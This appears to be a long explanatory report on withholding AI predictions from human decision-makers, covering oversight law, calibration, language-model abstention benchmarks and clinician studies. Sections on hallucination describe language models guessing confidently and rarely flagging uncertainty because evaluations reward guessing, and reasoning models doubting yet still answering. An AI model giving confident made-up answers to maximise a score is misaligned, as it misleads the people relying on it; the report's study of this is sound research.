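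Bail is also an unusually favourable test for an algorithm, because the law in this city gave judges a single aim that researchers could measure. When sentencing someone, a judge may consider punishment and rehabilitation as well as the risk of another crime. An algorithm that predicts only reoffending could do better than the judge on that measure even if all her overrides were justified.

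## The case for reserving some decisions to people

Even if an algorithm could weigh punishment and rehabilitation as well as any judge, many people would still want a judge to pass the sentence. They want the offender to be able to speak to whoever decides, and they want that person to give reasons and answer for the result. If these are good grounds for requiring a judge, they apply however accurate the algorithm is, and a rule that hands over cases only when the algorithm is uncertain cannot satisfy them.

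### Being heard, getting reasons and holding someone responsible

A hearing matters most when a case has a feature that nobody planned for. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that algorithms follow rules fixed in advance, whereas a judge or social worker can adapt to unusual circumstances. For example, a disabled woman whose husband has just gone into hospital may need more help at home this month. She can explain this to a social worker, but a model whose inputs don't include whether her husband is at home will give her the same hours as before.

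In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that some disabled people received under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Johnson and colleagues describe one beneficiary who asked the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by people. Nobody at the state could explain why this person's hours had fallen.

The reasons people give are not always their real ones. Some of the bail judges in the previous section detained more low-risk defendants just after someone else's violent crime, and presumably none of them gave that as the reason. But even an insincere reason is useful to a defendant, who can show an appeal court that it is false or irrelevant. A simple points-based algorithm can also supply reasons that a defendant can challenge, so the argument is stronger against systems that nobody can explain.

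Green argues that if a government lets an algorithm decide first and offers a human review to anyone who objects, the burden falls on people the decision has already harmed. Many of them won't know they can ask for a review, or won't have the means to, and the review may be slow.

Having a person sign off on a decision is not enough to ensure accountability. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and wants to prevent harm. The first three conditions also make someone morally responsible. A loan officer with 90 seconds per application may have the power to reject the model's advice, but he doesn't know enough about each case to use that power, so it would be unfair to blame him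 for the model's mistakes.

These arguments don't support a right to a human decision in every case. Green accepts that a general right may be unwise, but thinks justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethical questions or depends on context. He sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how far rigorous testing shows that the algorithm can be trusted.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
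|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with algorithms where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with algorithms where research shows a benefit |

Whether a patient has COPD is a question of fact, so a well-tested model could have a large role in answering it. Sentencing belongs in the right-hand column, but bail is harder to place. Green says that judges must balance factors that risk assessments leave out, but the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied gave judges a single aim. Reserving bail decisions to people would do some harm, since most of the judges chose worse than the algorithm, and low-risk defendants who are jailed may take little comfort from knowing that a person made the decision.

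### A standing bar on AI

An organisation that reserves some decisions to people has to choose whether those people may see the algorithm's prediction. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated decisions about bail or sentencing. Those who saw a risk assessment gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without noticing. An accurate score can therefore distort a decision that is supposed to balance several aims, which is a reason not to show it to judges at all.

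A standing bar withholds AI assistance in every case, while selective abstention withholds it only when the model's confidence is low. That confidence has no bearing on whether someone deserves a hearing. Someone with an unusual story may need a hearing more when the model's confidence is 99%, because staff are then least likely to check its output.

A bar on AI assistance removes it from the cases where it helps most. In the invented 1,000 cases, people who see only the confident predictions make 894 correct decisions. Suppose that without those predictions they would be 85% accurate on the 800 confident cases, instead of 93%. Under a complete bar, they would make 680 + 150 = 830 correct decisions, or 64 fewer. Few patients would accept 64 extra mistakes to get an unaided diagnosis. Sentencing decisions have no agreed right answer, so the loss is harder to state, and people who value a human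 decision may find it easier to accept.

A ban is also easier to enforce. An auditor only has to check whether anyone opened the tool, not whether the model is well calibrated or a manager has quietly moved the threshold.

### Why organisations give up algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon algorithms, from chatbots to predictive policing systems. In 24 of the 40 cases, the organisation had abandoned the algorithm, mostly by its own choice. The researchers chose cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct what happened, so 60% can't be taken as the success rate of such campaigns in general.

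In these campaigns, critics typically discovered the system or the harm it did, then gathered and publicised evidence. They then argued with the system's owner, who decided whether to repair, keep or drop it. A system's effects could continue even after its owner dropped it, because most owners didn't reconsider the decisions they had already made with it, and some vendors sold the same product elsewhere.

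Many of the algorithms worked badly, so the study can't show how people would react to accurate ones. But critics also objected to harms that greater accuracy would not have prevented. A better surveillance system, for example, could separate more families. Some owners valued automation because they thought nurses assessing patients had "too much empathy" to cut hours of care, but that empathy is one reason people want a human to decide.

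Publicity often ended the use of an algorithm faster than the courts did. Oregon's human services department decided to halt a four-year pilot of a child welfare algorithm two weeks after the Associated Press reported on the risks of a similar tool. When courts or government agencies forced an algorithm out of use, it always took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost care spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement. Johnson and colleagues find that new laws banning a specific kind of algorithm take far less time and money than lawsuits under existing law.

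An algorithm was harder to abandon when other work depended on it. After courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials scrambled to set up a new process and train human assessors. An organisation that practises algorithmic resignation may avoid this problem because its staff already decide some cases unaided.

### What the law requires

The EU's limits on solely automated decisions come from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Green notes that, read literally, the rule lets an organisation avoid these limits by adding even nominal human involvement.

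The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed that loophole. *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) concerned a woman who failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A credit agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because someone at a bank makes the final decision on the loan.

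Britain moved the other way when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law. *Data protection and electronic privacy reform* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the change as a move from "can't, unless…" to "can, so long as…". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

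An organisation in Britain may now make most significant decisions by machine alone. It must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, have a person intervene and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or race. A machine can make these alone only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law requires or permits it and there is a substantial public interest. A hospital that let a model choose treatments would probably face these stricter rules, while most lenders would not.

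A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and lets the government specify by regulation what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. The test is much weaker for the intelligence services, whose process only has to give someone an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision.

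The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* summarises Article 14 of the Act (2026) as requiring designs that let people understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to trained people with enough authority. These rules do not require anyone to decide unaided, and awareness may be a weak defence against over-reliance, because that bias can survive training.

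These duties are not yet in force. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Some American rules reserve decisions to people more directly. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make those decisions after considering the patient's own circumstances. Bhatt and Sargeant cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a reason to prepare for regulation, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

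### Whether resignation secures compliance

Bhatt and Sargeant argue that barring access to AI can help an organisation comply with rules like Article 22 of the GDPR. This is plausible for a complete bar, because a decision made without AI can't be solely automated, but much less plausible for selective abstention.

Sargeant and colleagues point out that abstention removes only the uncertain predictions. Staff still see the confident ones, without a warning, and may approve them without thinking. In the invented 1,000 cases, 800 decisions could in effect be automated. Abstention might even encourage unthinking approval, because staff who know that the system withholds its uncertain predictions have a reason to trust the rest.

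The British rules also give organisations an incentive to add a person to the process. If a lender's staff accept every prediction without checking it, and this legally counts as meaningful involvement, the applicant loses the safeguards she would have had under full automation. Sargeant and colleagues warn that friction could become a "compliance device" in the same way. The lender would still have to obey equality law, which may forbid a policy that puts some groups at an unjustified disadvantage.

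A regulator can't identify rubber-stamping just by counting how often people agree with the system. Green describes European and British guidance that treats very frequent agreement as a sign that decisions are solely automated. But the model in the invented example is right on 768 of its 800 confident cases, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it 96% of the time. Someone who overrode 32 predictions at random would agree just as often, but on average would correct only about one error and overturn about 31 right answers.

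Besides written reasons, Sargeant and colleagues want organisations to record the model's uncertainty, whether the system withheld or flagged the prediction, and whether the person agreed. A regulator could then compare overrides with later outcomes where these are known, and could also check how long staff spent on each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even the closest form of human control turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases.

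### Green's criticism of human oversight

Green thinks careless reviewers are only part of the problem. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some policies restricted solely automated decisions, some required that people keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone who could understand and override the system. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably provide any of these forms of oversight. They often follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations can make them trust a system more even when it is wrong.

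This leads Green to a second criticism, that oversight makes flawed systems look safe. He gives the example of *State v. Loomis*, where the court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. Green argues that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

Oversight can also shift blame downwards. After a facial recognition system contributed to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the companies behind the system blamed its users too. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors, who chose to put such a system into use, more responsible than the detectives.

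Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and designs that help people decide. In one such design, the system produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the list has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the list, and on some tasks this makes decisions more accurate. Sterz and colleagues want organisations to create the conditions for effective oversight, for example by avoiding jobs too dull for anyone to keep paying attention.

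Green agrees that better design may help, and that some experiments have found benefits from making people decide before they see advice. But he doubts that better design can fully solve the problem, because checking the work of a system that outperforms you is often harder than doing the work yourself. He also argues that better checking would not justify a system that is unjust even when it is accurate, as he believes police facial recognition is.

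He proposes that an agency should explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public should then review and approve the plan before the agency can use the algorithm. He doesn't want governments to remove the human or to reject every algorithm.

Algorithmic resignation avoids part of the first criticism, since a clinician who can't see a prediction doesn't have to judge whether to follow it. The second still applies, because a hospital could point to the predictions it withholds as proof of caution while still using a poor model for everything else. If an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm often, Green advises it to improve the algorithm or stop using it. A hospital that has to withhold half of its model's predictions should probably do the same.

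Resignation fits Green's proposal in one respect. The organisation decides when to withhold AI assistance, so it can't easily blame front-line staff for that choice. If it also had to publish its threshold and the supporting evidence, outsiders could hold its leaders to account.

### Who answers for an error

Bhatt and Sargeant begin with *Molander v. Tesla* (2023), in which the jury decided that the car had no manufacturing defect. They write more broadly that the driver "was ultimately held responsible", which makes the case seem to show that a warning protects the company that gives it.

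A later case, *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), ended differently. A driver using Autopilot in Florida had bent down to look for his phone when his car killed a woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla designed Autopilot for motorways but chose not to stop drivers from using it on other roads. They came close to arguing that Tesla should have practised algorithmic resignation.

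The Florida verdict supports Bhatt and Sargeant's view that a company should build limits into a system instead of relying on instructions to the user. But two jury verdicts on different facts don't establish a general rule, and doctors work under different law from carmakers.

Withholding a prediction seems to make responsibility clearer. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A clinician with no COPD score can't do this. But her hospital chose which cases to leave to her, and those are likely to be the hardest. In the invented example, staff make 56 errors on the 800 confident cases and 50 on the 200 withheld ones. Almost half of their errors come from a fifth of the cases, so a manager who ignored the policy could easily mistake the difficulty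 of those cases for poor performance.

In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) separate responsibility for doing a task, which a manager can delegate, from accountability for making sure that someone does it well, which a manager usually can't. They warn that staff often have to answer for decisions they make with systems they had no say in choosing. On this view, the clinician is responsible for examining her patient properly, and the hospital's managers are accountable for the threshold and for giving her enough time.

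Withholding also creates a legal risk that Bhatt and Sargeant don't discuss. In the invented example, 120 of the 200 withheld predictions are right. If a clinician missed a patient's COPD in one of those 120 cases, the patient could argue that the hospital hid a correct prediction from the clinician. To defend itself, the hospital would need evidence that its clinicians make fewer mistakes on such cases when they can't see the model's answer.

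## Whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong

A hospital that withholds uncertain predictions relies on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. If mistakes were just as common among the confident predictions, this would work no better than withholding predictions at random.

### Randomness and gaps in knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. A borrower with a good record may lose her job next year, and the bank cannot predict whether she will, however much data it has about past borrowers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, often because its training data contained too few similar cases. A COPD model trained mostly on people over 60 may have high epistemic uncertainty about a breathless 30-year-old.

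A person can often fill a gap in the model's knowledge. For example, a clinician who has treated many young patients may recognise asthma. But people can't predict chance events better than a model can, so withholding a prediction because of aleatoric uncertainty rarely helps. It can help when the apparent randomness comes only from missing information that a clinician can ask about, such as a patient's smoking history.

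A 50% prediction has an entropy of 1 bit whichever kind of uncertainty lies behind it. To separate the two, developers can train several models on different samples of the same records and see how far they disagree:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models + disagreement.

If two models both give 50%, they don't disagree, and all of the uncertainty looks like randomness. If one gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50%, so the total entropy is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.29 bits. The other 0.71 bits come from disagreement, which suggests a gap in the data that a person might fill. This method can fail if all the records have the same gap, because the models may then agree on a wrong answer.

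### Measuring calibration

A hospital can check a model's calibration by grouping the model's past predictions by confidence and counting how many in each group were right. The table does this for the 1,000 invented cases from earlier sections and for 1,000 more at a second hospital that bought the same model.

| Stated confidence | Cases at each hospital | Right at first hospital | Right at second hospital |
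|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 54% | 51% |
| 65% | 100 | 66% | 58% |
| 90% | 300 | 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 500 | 99.6% | 93% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated and observed figures over all the cases:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |stated confidenceₖ − share rightₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of cases in group k and n is the total. The error is 0.5 percentage points at the first hospital and 7.7 at the second. An average like this can hide poor calibration for particular groups of patients.

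With an entropy threshold of 0.9, both hospitals withhold the same 200 predictions, so coverage is 80% at each and the screens look the same. But clinicians see 32 wrong predictions at the first hospital and 101 at the second.

Calibration can deteriorate like this just because a disease is rarer. Suppose a clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia uses a model trained on patients of whom 31% had it, the rate in the hospital data that Jabbour and colleagues used. If the disease looks the same in both places, a patient to whom the model gives an 80% chance of pneumonia actually has about a 50% chance. The system would show the 80% without a warning, although it should count as one of the clinic's most doubtful predictions. The clinic can correct the figure if it knows how common pneumonia is among its own patients. A new X-ray machine may distort the scores in ways that are harder to correct.

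A model can also be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates them perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The invented model scores 0.87 at the first hospital and 0.74 at the second.

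### Confident errors and unfamiliar cases

Even at the first hospital, 32 of the model's 112 mistakes have a stated confidence of 90% or more. To catch 30 of these, the hospital would have to withhold every prediction below 99% confidence, which would also hide 270 correct predictions. At the second hospital, the same policy would still show 35 mistakes. No threshold can remove the errors that the model makes with its highest confidence.

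These errors may also be the most harmful, because the radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues became far less accurate when the AI's prediction was badly wrong.

Unfamiliar cases are one source of confident errors. Suppose that in a simple model the logarithm of the odds of disease rises linearly with some measurement, and that a patient at the edge of the training data gets odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% chance of disease. A patient whose measurement is twice as far from the 50% point gets odds of 361 to 1, or 99.7%, although the training data included no one like her. Neural networks are more complicated, but their usual training doesn't make them less confident about inputs unlike the training data.

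An organisation therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases. The system could measure how far a new patient's data are from the nearest training cases, and withhold its prediction if the distance is too large. This check may miss a new disease that looks like an old one. Early in 2020, for example, a COVID-19 patient's chest X-ray could resemble many earlier X-rays of other kinds of pneumonia.

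False alarms are also a problem when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 are unlike the training data, and the check flags 9 of them along with 5% of everyone else. It will flag about 59 patients, about 50 of whom are similar to the training data. Withholding the prediction for all 59 may be acceptable if clinicians do nearly as well without it, but they lose a lot of good advice so that the check can catch nine cases.

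### Confidence in a language model's answers

Language models usually give users text without a probability, so people tend to judge a model's confidence from its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 142 factual questions and five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once without a key detail. One incomplete question was "Of which tribe was this chief?", which left out Geronimo's name.

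Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". When the models guessed at a missing detail and got the answer wrong, they hedged about as often as on other wrong answers. The AUROC for their wording was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The published figures imply that withholding every hedged answer would have hidden about 200 of the 1,169 answers, but lowered the error rate among the rest only from 44% to 40%.

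Training may teach language models to sound confident, because the people who rate their answers often prefer confident and fluent ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

An organisation could instead ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities when the researchers worded the request well. It also cites several papers in which such estimates had limited accuracy or didn't carry over well to new tasks.

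Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model without the necessary knowledge may give incompatible answers. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. The system groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and then calculates the entropy of the groups' shares.

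In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their entropy is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers, so a system using this method would withhold them.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal guessing, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently. In an example from the same paper, a model was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. If it had answered 2 every time, the entropy would have been zero even though the answer was wrong.

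In a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they weren't. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
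|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. Even so, between 13% and 37% of the answers that passed were wrong, so a hospital could not treat agreement between two answers as proof that they are correct.

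### Training models to abstain

A developer can train a model to say "I don't know", but most of the usual tests don't reward that answer. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam in which students lose nothing by guessing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and an abstention earns none, so guessing gives the better average score whenever p is above zero.

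A penalty for mistakes changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering is worthwhile only when p − (1 − p)L is positive, or

p > L / (1 + L).

A penalty L of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. This is Chow's rule again, with his cost of abstaining, c, equal to 1 / (1 + L).

The 2026 paper found that only one of ten widely used evaluations gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. It proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and otherwise abstain. But when the researchers stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the table scored below zero with single answers, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

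The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but it doesn't prove that scoring is the main reason models guess. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some evidence from training by testing Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The models generally became better at abstaining during the first two stages, except on questions that lacked necessary background. They became worse in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. One would expect this if rewarding only right answers encourages guessing.

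The AbstentionBench benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. A model passes if its response identifies what is missing, expresses uncertainty or declines to answer.

The 20 models they tested did very well on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%, even in mathematics and science. Some reasoning models expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models' internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable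 problems, even when the models fail to abstain.

On questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, models that gave more accurate answers tended to be worse at abstaining. An organisation therefore can't assume that a more accurate model will abstain when its information is out of date.

A carefully written instruction to abstain on these kinds of questions improved the results without causing many needless abstentions. Organisations can add such an instruction themselves, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it solves the underlying problem.

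The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones abstain much more often on questions of fact. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks them expert-level questions in fields such as law and health, and scores them by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By October 2026, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, even though the company had removed the easiest questions.

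Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, although another model answered more questions correctly. Its published results imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and left the rest unanswered or partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly but about 22% wrongly. A firm whose staff check every answer might prefer Claude, but one that wants the system to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong would do better with Gemini.

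Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave a wrong answer on only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. But since it ranked no higher than third overall, it can't have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly, so it must have left about half of them without a full answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* correctly argues that models can avoid made-up answers by abstaining, but a model that never answered anything would avoid them too.

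These results concern remembered facts. A model that declines to guess an obscure date may still answer confidently when a patient's notes omit something important. AbstentionBench tests something closer to the second case.

### Agents that stop and ask

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email or a booking site. If an instruction is unclear, it can stop and ask the user. Asking makes sense when

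(chance of a wrong guess) × (cost of the mistake) > (cost of the interruption).

Suppose interrupting the user costs £2 of her time. Before buying a non-refundable £200 ticket, the agent should check the date with her if the chance that it has the wrong one is above 1%. If it is drafting an email that she will read anyway, and a bad draft would waste £4 of her time, it should ask only if the chance of a bad draft is above 50%.

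The longer a task runs, the more likely an agent is to make a wrong assumption. If the chance is 2% at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one wrong assumption is 64%. Asking at every step would interrupt the user 50 times, and she might as well do the work herself. A sensible agent would ask its questions together at the start, and ask again before any step that is hard to undo.

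Sadi and colleagues measured how often five chatbots asked for clarification or declined to answer when a question lacked a key detail. They did so 34% of the time, with little difference between models. They answered the other 66%, and got 52% of those answers wrong. Only about 6% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. The models failed to answer only 12 of the 710 complete questions, and most of those 12 contained the phrase "which of the following" without listing the options.

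So these models asked too rarely. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models also abstained too rarely, though they were usually right when they did. But Sadi and colleagues told their models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking, and some of the incomplete questions still contained enough clues to answer. An agent could also behave differently from a chatbot, because it can look up some missing details. A company should therefore test its agents on its own tasks. The tests should include complete instructions as well as incomplete ones, because otherwise an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score.

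### Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

An organisation first has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that treating someone who doesn't have COPD counts as a loss of 1, missing a case as 9, and withholding a prediction as 0.5. If p is the chance that a patient has COPD, the expected loss is 1 − p from treating and 9p from not treating. The hospital should withhold the prediction when both are above 0.5, which is when p is between about 6% and 50%.

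An entropy threshold of 0.9 withholds predictions between 32% and 68%. It would show an estimate of 10% as a confident "no", although at 10% treating and not treating have the same expected loss of 0.9. It would also hide an estimate of 60%, which is high enough to justify treatment. Entropy is greatest at 50%, so it is a poor guide when one error is much worse than the other.

The right cut-off also depends on how confident the person already is. Corvelo Benz and colleagues consider the case in which the chance of disease never falls as either the clinician or the model becomes more confident that it is present. They prove that the best rule is then to act when the model's probability is above a cut-off that depends on the costs and the clinician's confidence. A clinician who already suspects COPD should act on a lower score than one who doesn't, so a single threshold for a whole hospital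 is a compromise.

The hospital needs recent records of its own patients, because a supplier's figures come from somewhere else. It should choose the threshold on one set of records and test it on another, or the result will look better than it is. The test set also has to be large. If the true error rate among the displayed predictions is 4%, a sample of 100 could easily contain as few as one error or as many as eight. With a sample of 1,000, the measured rate would usually be within about 1.2 percentage points of the true one.

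The records also have to include patients whom clinicians did not suspect of having COPD. If only suspected cases get a confirming test, the hospital will never learn about many of the cases that both the clinicians and the model missed. It could follow up a random sample of patients, whatever the model predicted. To find out whether withholding predictions helps, it could also show them in a small random share of the cases where it would normally withhold them, and compare those decisions with the unaided ones.

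A model update can make the threshold invalid even if the new version gets the same cases right. Suppose the update doubles the logarithm of the odds for every prediction. A prediction of 60% becomes 69%, and its entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.89. The system would now display a prediction that it used to withhold, even though the prediction is no more accurate.

Developers can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant estimated from local records. In this example, dividing by 2 restores the old probabilities. Scaling can't repair confident errors, because it keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence. A wrong answer that ranked above most of the right ones will still rank above them.

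Replacing one model with another can have larger effects. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the same factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A firm that compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference in abstentions and errors, which matters most for withholding.

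Before clinicians see a new version, the hospital can run it in the background on current patients and compare its errors and coverage with the old version's. The comparison must use the same cases for both versions. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on its revised benchmark because the questions changed, not because the models became worse.

The hospital's contract should therefore prevent the supplier from changing the model without notice. Patients and equipment will still change, so the hospital also needs to recheck the model's errors regularly between updates. Coverage is easier to monitor because the software can count withheld predictions without waiting for a diagnosis, but monitoring it can completely miss an increase in errors. Both invented hospitals had 80% coverage, yet one displayed three times as many wrong predictions as the other.

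## How well people decide once assistance is withheld

Even if a hospital could identify every wrong prediction, hiding them would help only if its clinicians then decided well on their own. Most estimates of this benefit, including the CoDoC results, come from simulations that use decisions people made without AI. These simulations assume that a clinician who reads "the model defers to you" decides as she would in a hospital with no AI.

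The assumption could be wrong in either direction. The message might make her look more carefully, because it suggests the case is difficult. It might also make her less likely to treat a disease, because nothing on the screen indicates one.

### Clinicians who knew that a prediction was missing

Jabbour and colleagues designed their survey of 259 clinicians to test this. About three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the rest were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each read nine case histories of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the correct diagnoses.

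Everyone worked without AI on the first three cases. On the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's scores, and 134 saw the deferral message in place of some scores. The table covers only the diagnoses where the researchers had marked the model's prediction to be withheld, nearly always because it was wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Patients with the disease left untreated | Patients without the disease treated |
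|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Seeing these predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered 5 of the 12. The remaining gap of 7 points between the message and no AI could be chance. Jabbour and colleagues also report no significance test for the 5-point gain, because they compared each AI group only with the clinicians' work without AI. (The three columns come from separate statistical models, so the error rates don't add up exactly to the accuracy figures.)

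Withholding assistance returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI but did not reduce missed treatment. Of every 100 patients with a disease, clinicians who saw the message left about 11 more untreated than clinicians without AI did, a statistically significant difference.

Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure. If a missed treatment is three times as bad as an unnecessary one, then for 100 patients with a disease and 100 without, the 31 missed and 40 unnecessary treatments without AI give a total harm of 31 × 3 + 40 = 133. The total is 178 with the wrong predictions on display and 167 with the message, so withholding undoes only about a quarter of the harm the wrong predictions added. If the two errors were equally bad, it would undo about half.

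One weakness is that the cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected how they compare with the later ones. This can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, because both worked in the same order. Before the study began, the researchers had also registered the accuracy of diagnoses, not treatments, as their main outcome, although they report that diagnoses followed much the same pattern.

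One possible reason a neutral message led clinicians to miss a disease is that some read it as a "no", even though they had all confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for COPD may treat only the pneumonia.

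If the partial display is the problem, a hospital could hide all three scores whenever one of them is doubtful, but this would also hide correct predictions. The 28 withheld predictions in the survey belonged to 23 patients, and the model's other 41 predictions for those patients were mostly right. Training might solve the problem without hiding those predictions, if it taught clinicians to go through every deferred condition before choosing a treatment.

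### A filter that knew the answers

The researchers used the known correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. This design made sense for studying how people react to the message, because a poor filter would have made the results harder to interpret. But no hospital can filter a new patient's predictions this way, so the 5-point gain is closer to a best case than to a forecast.

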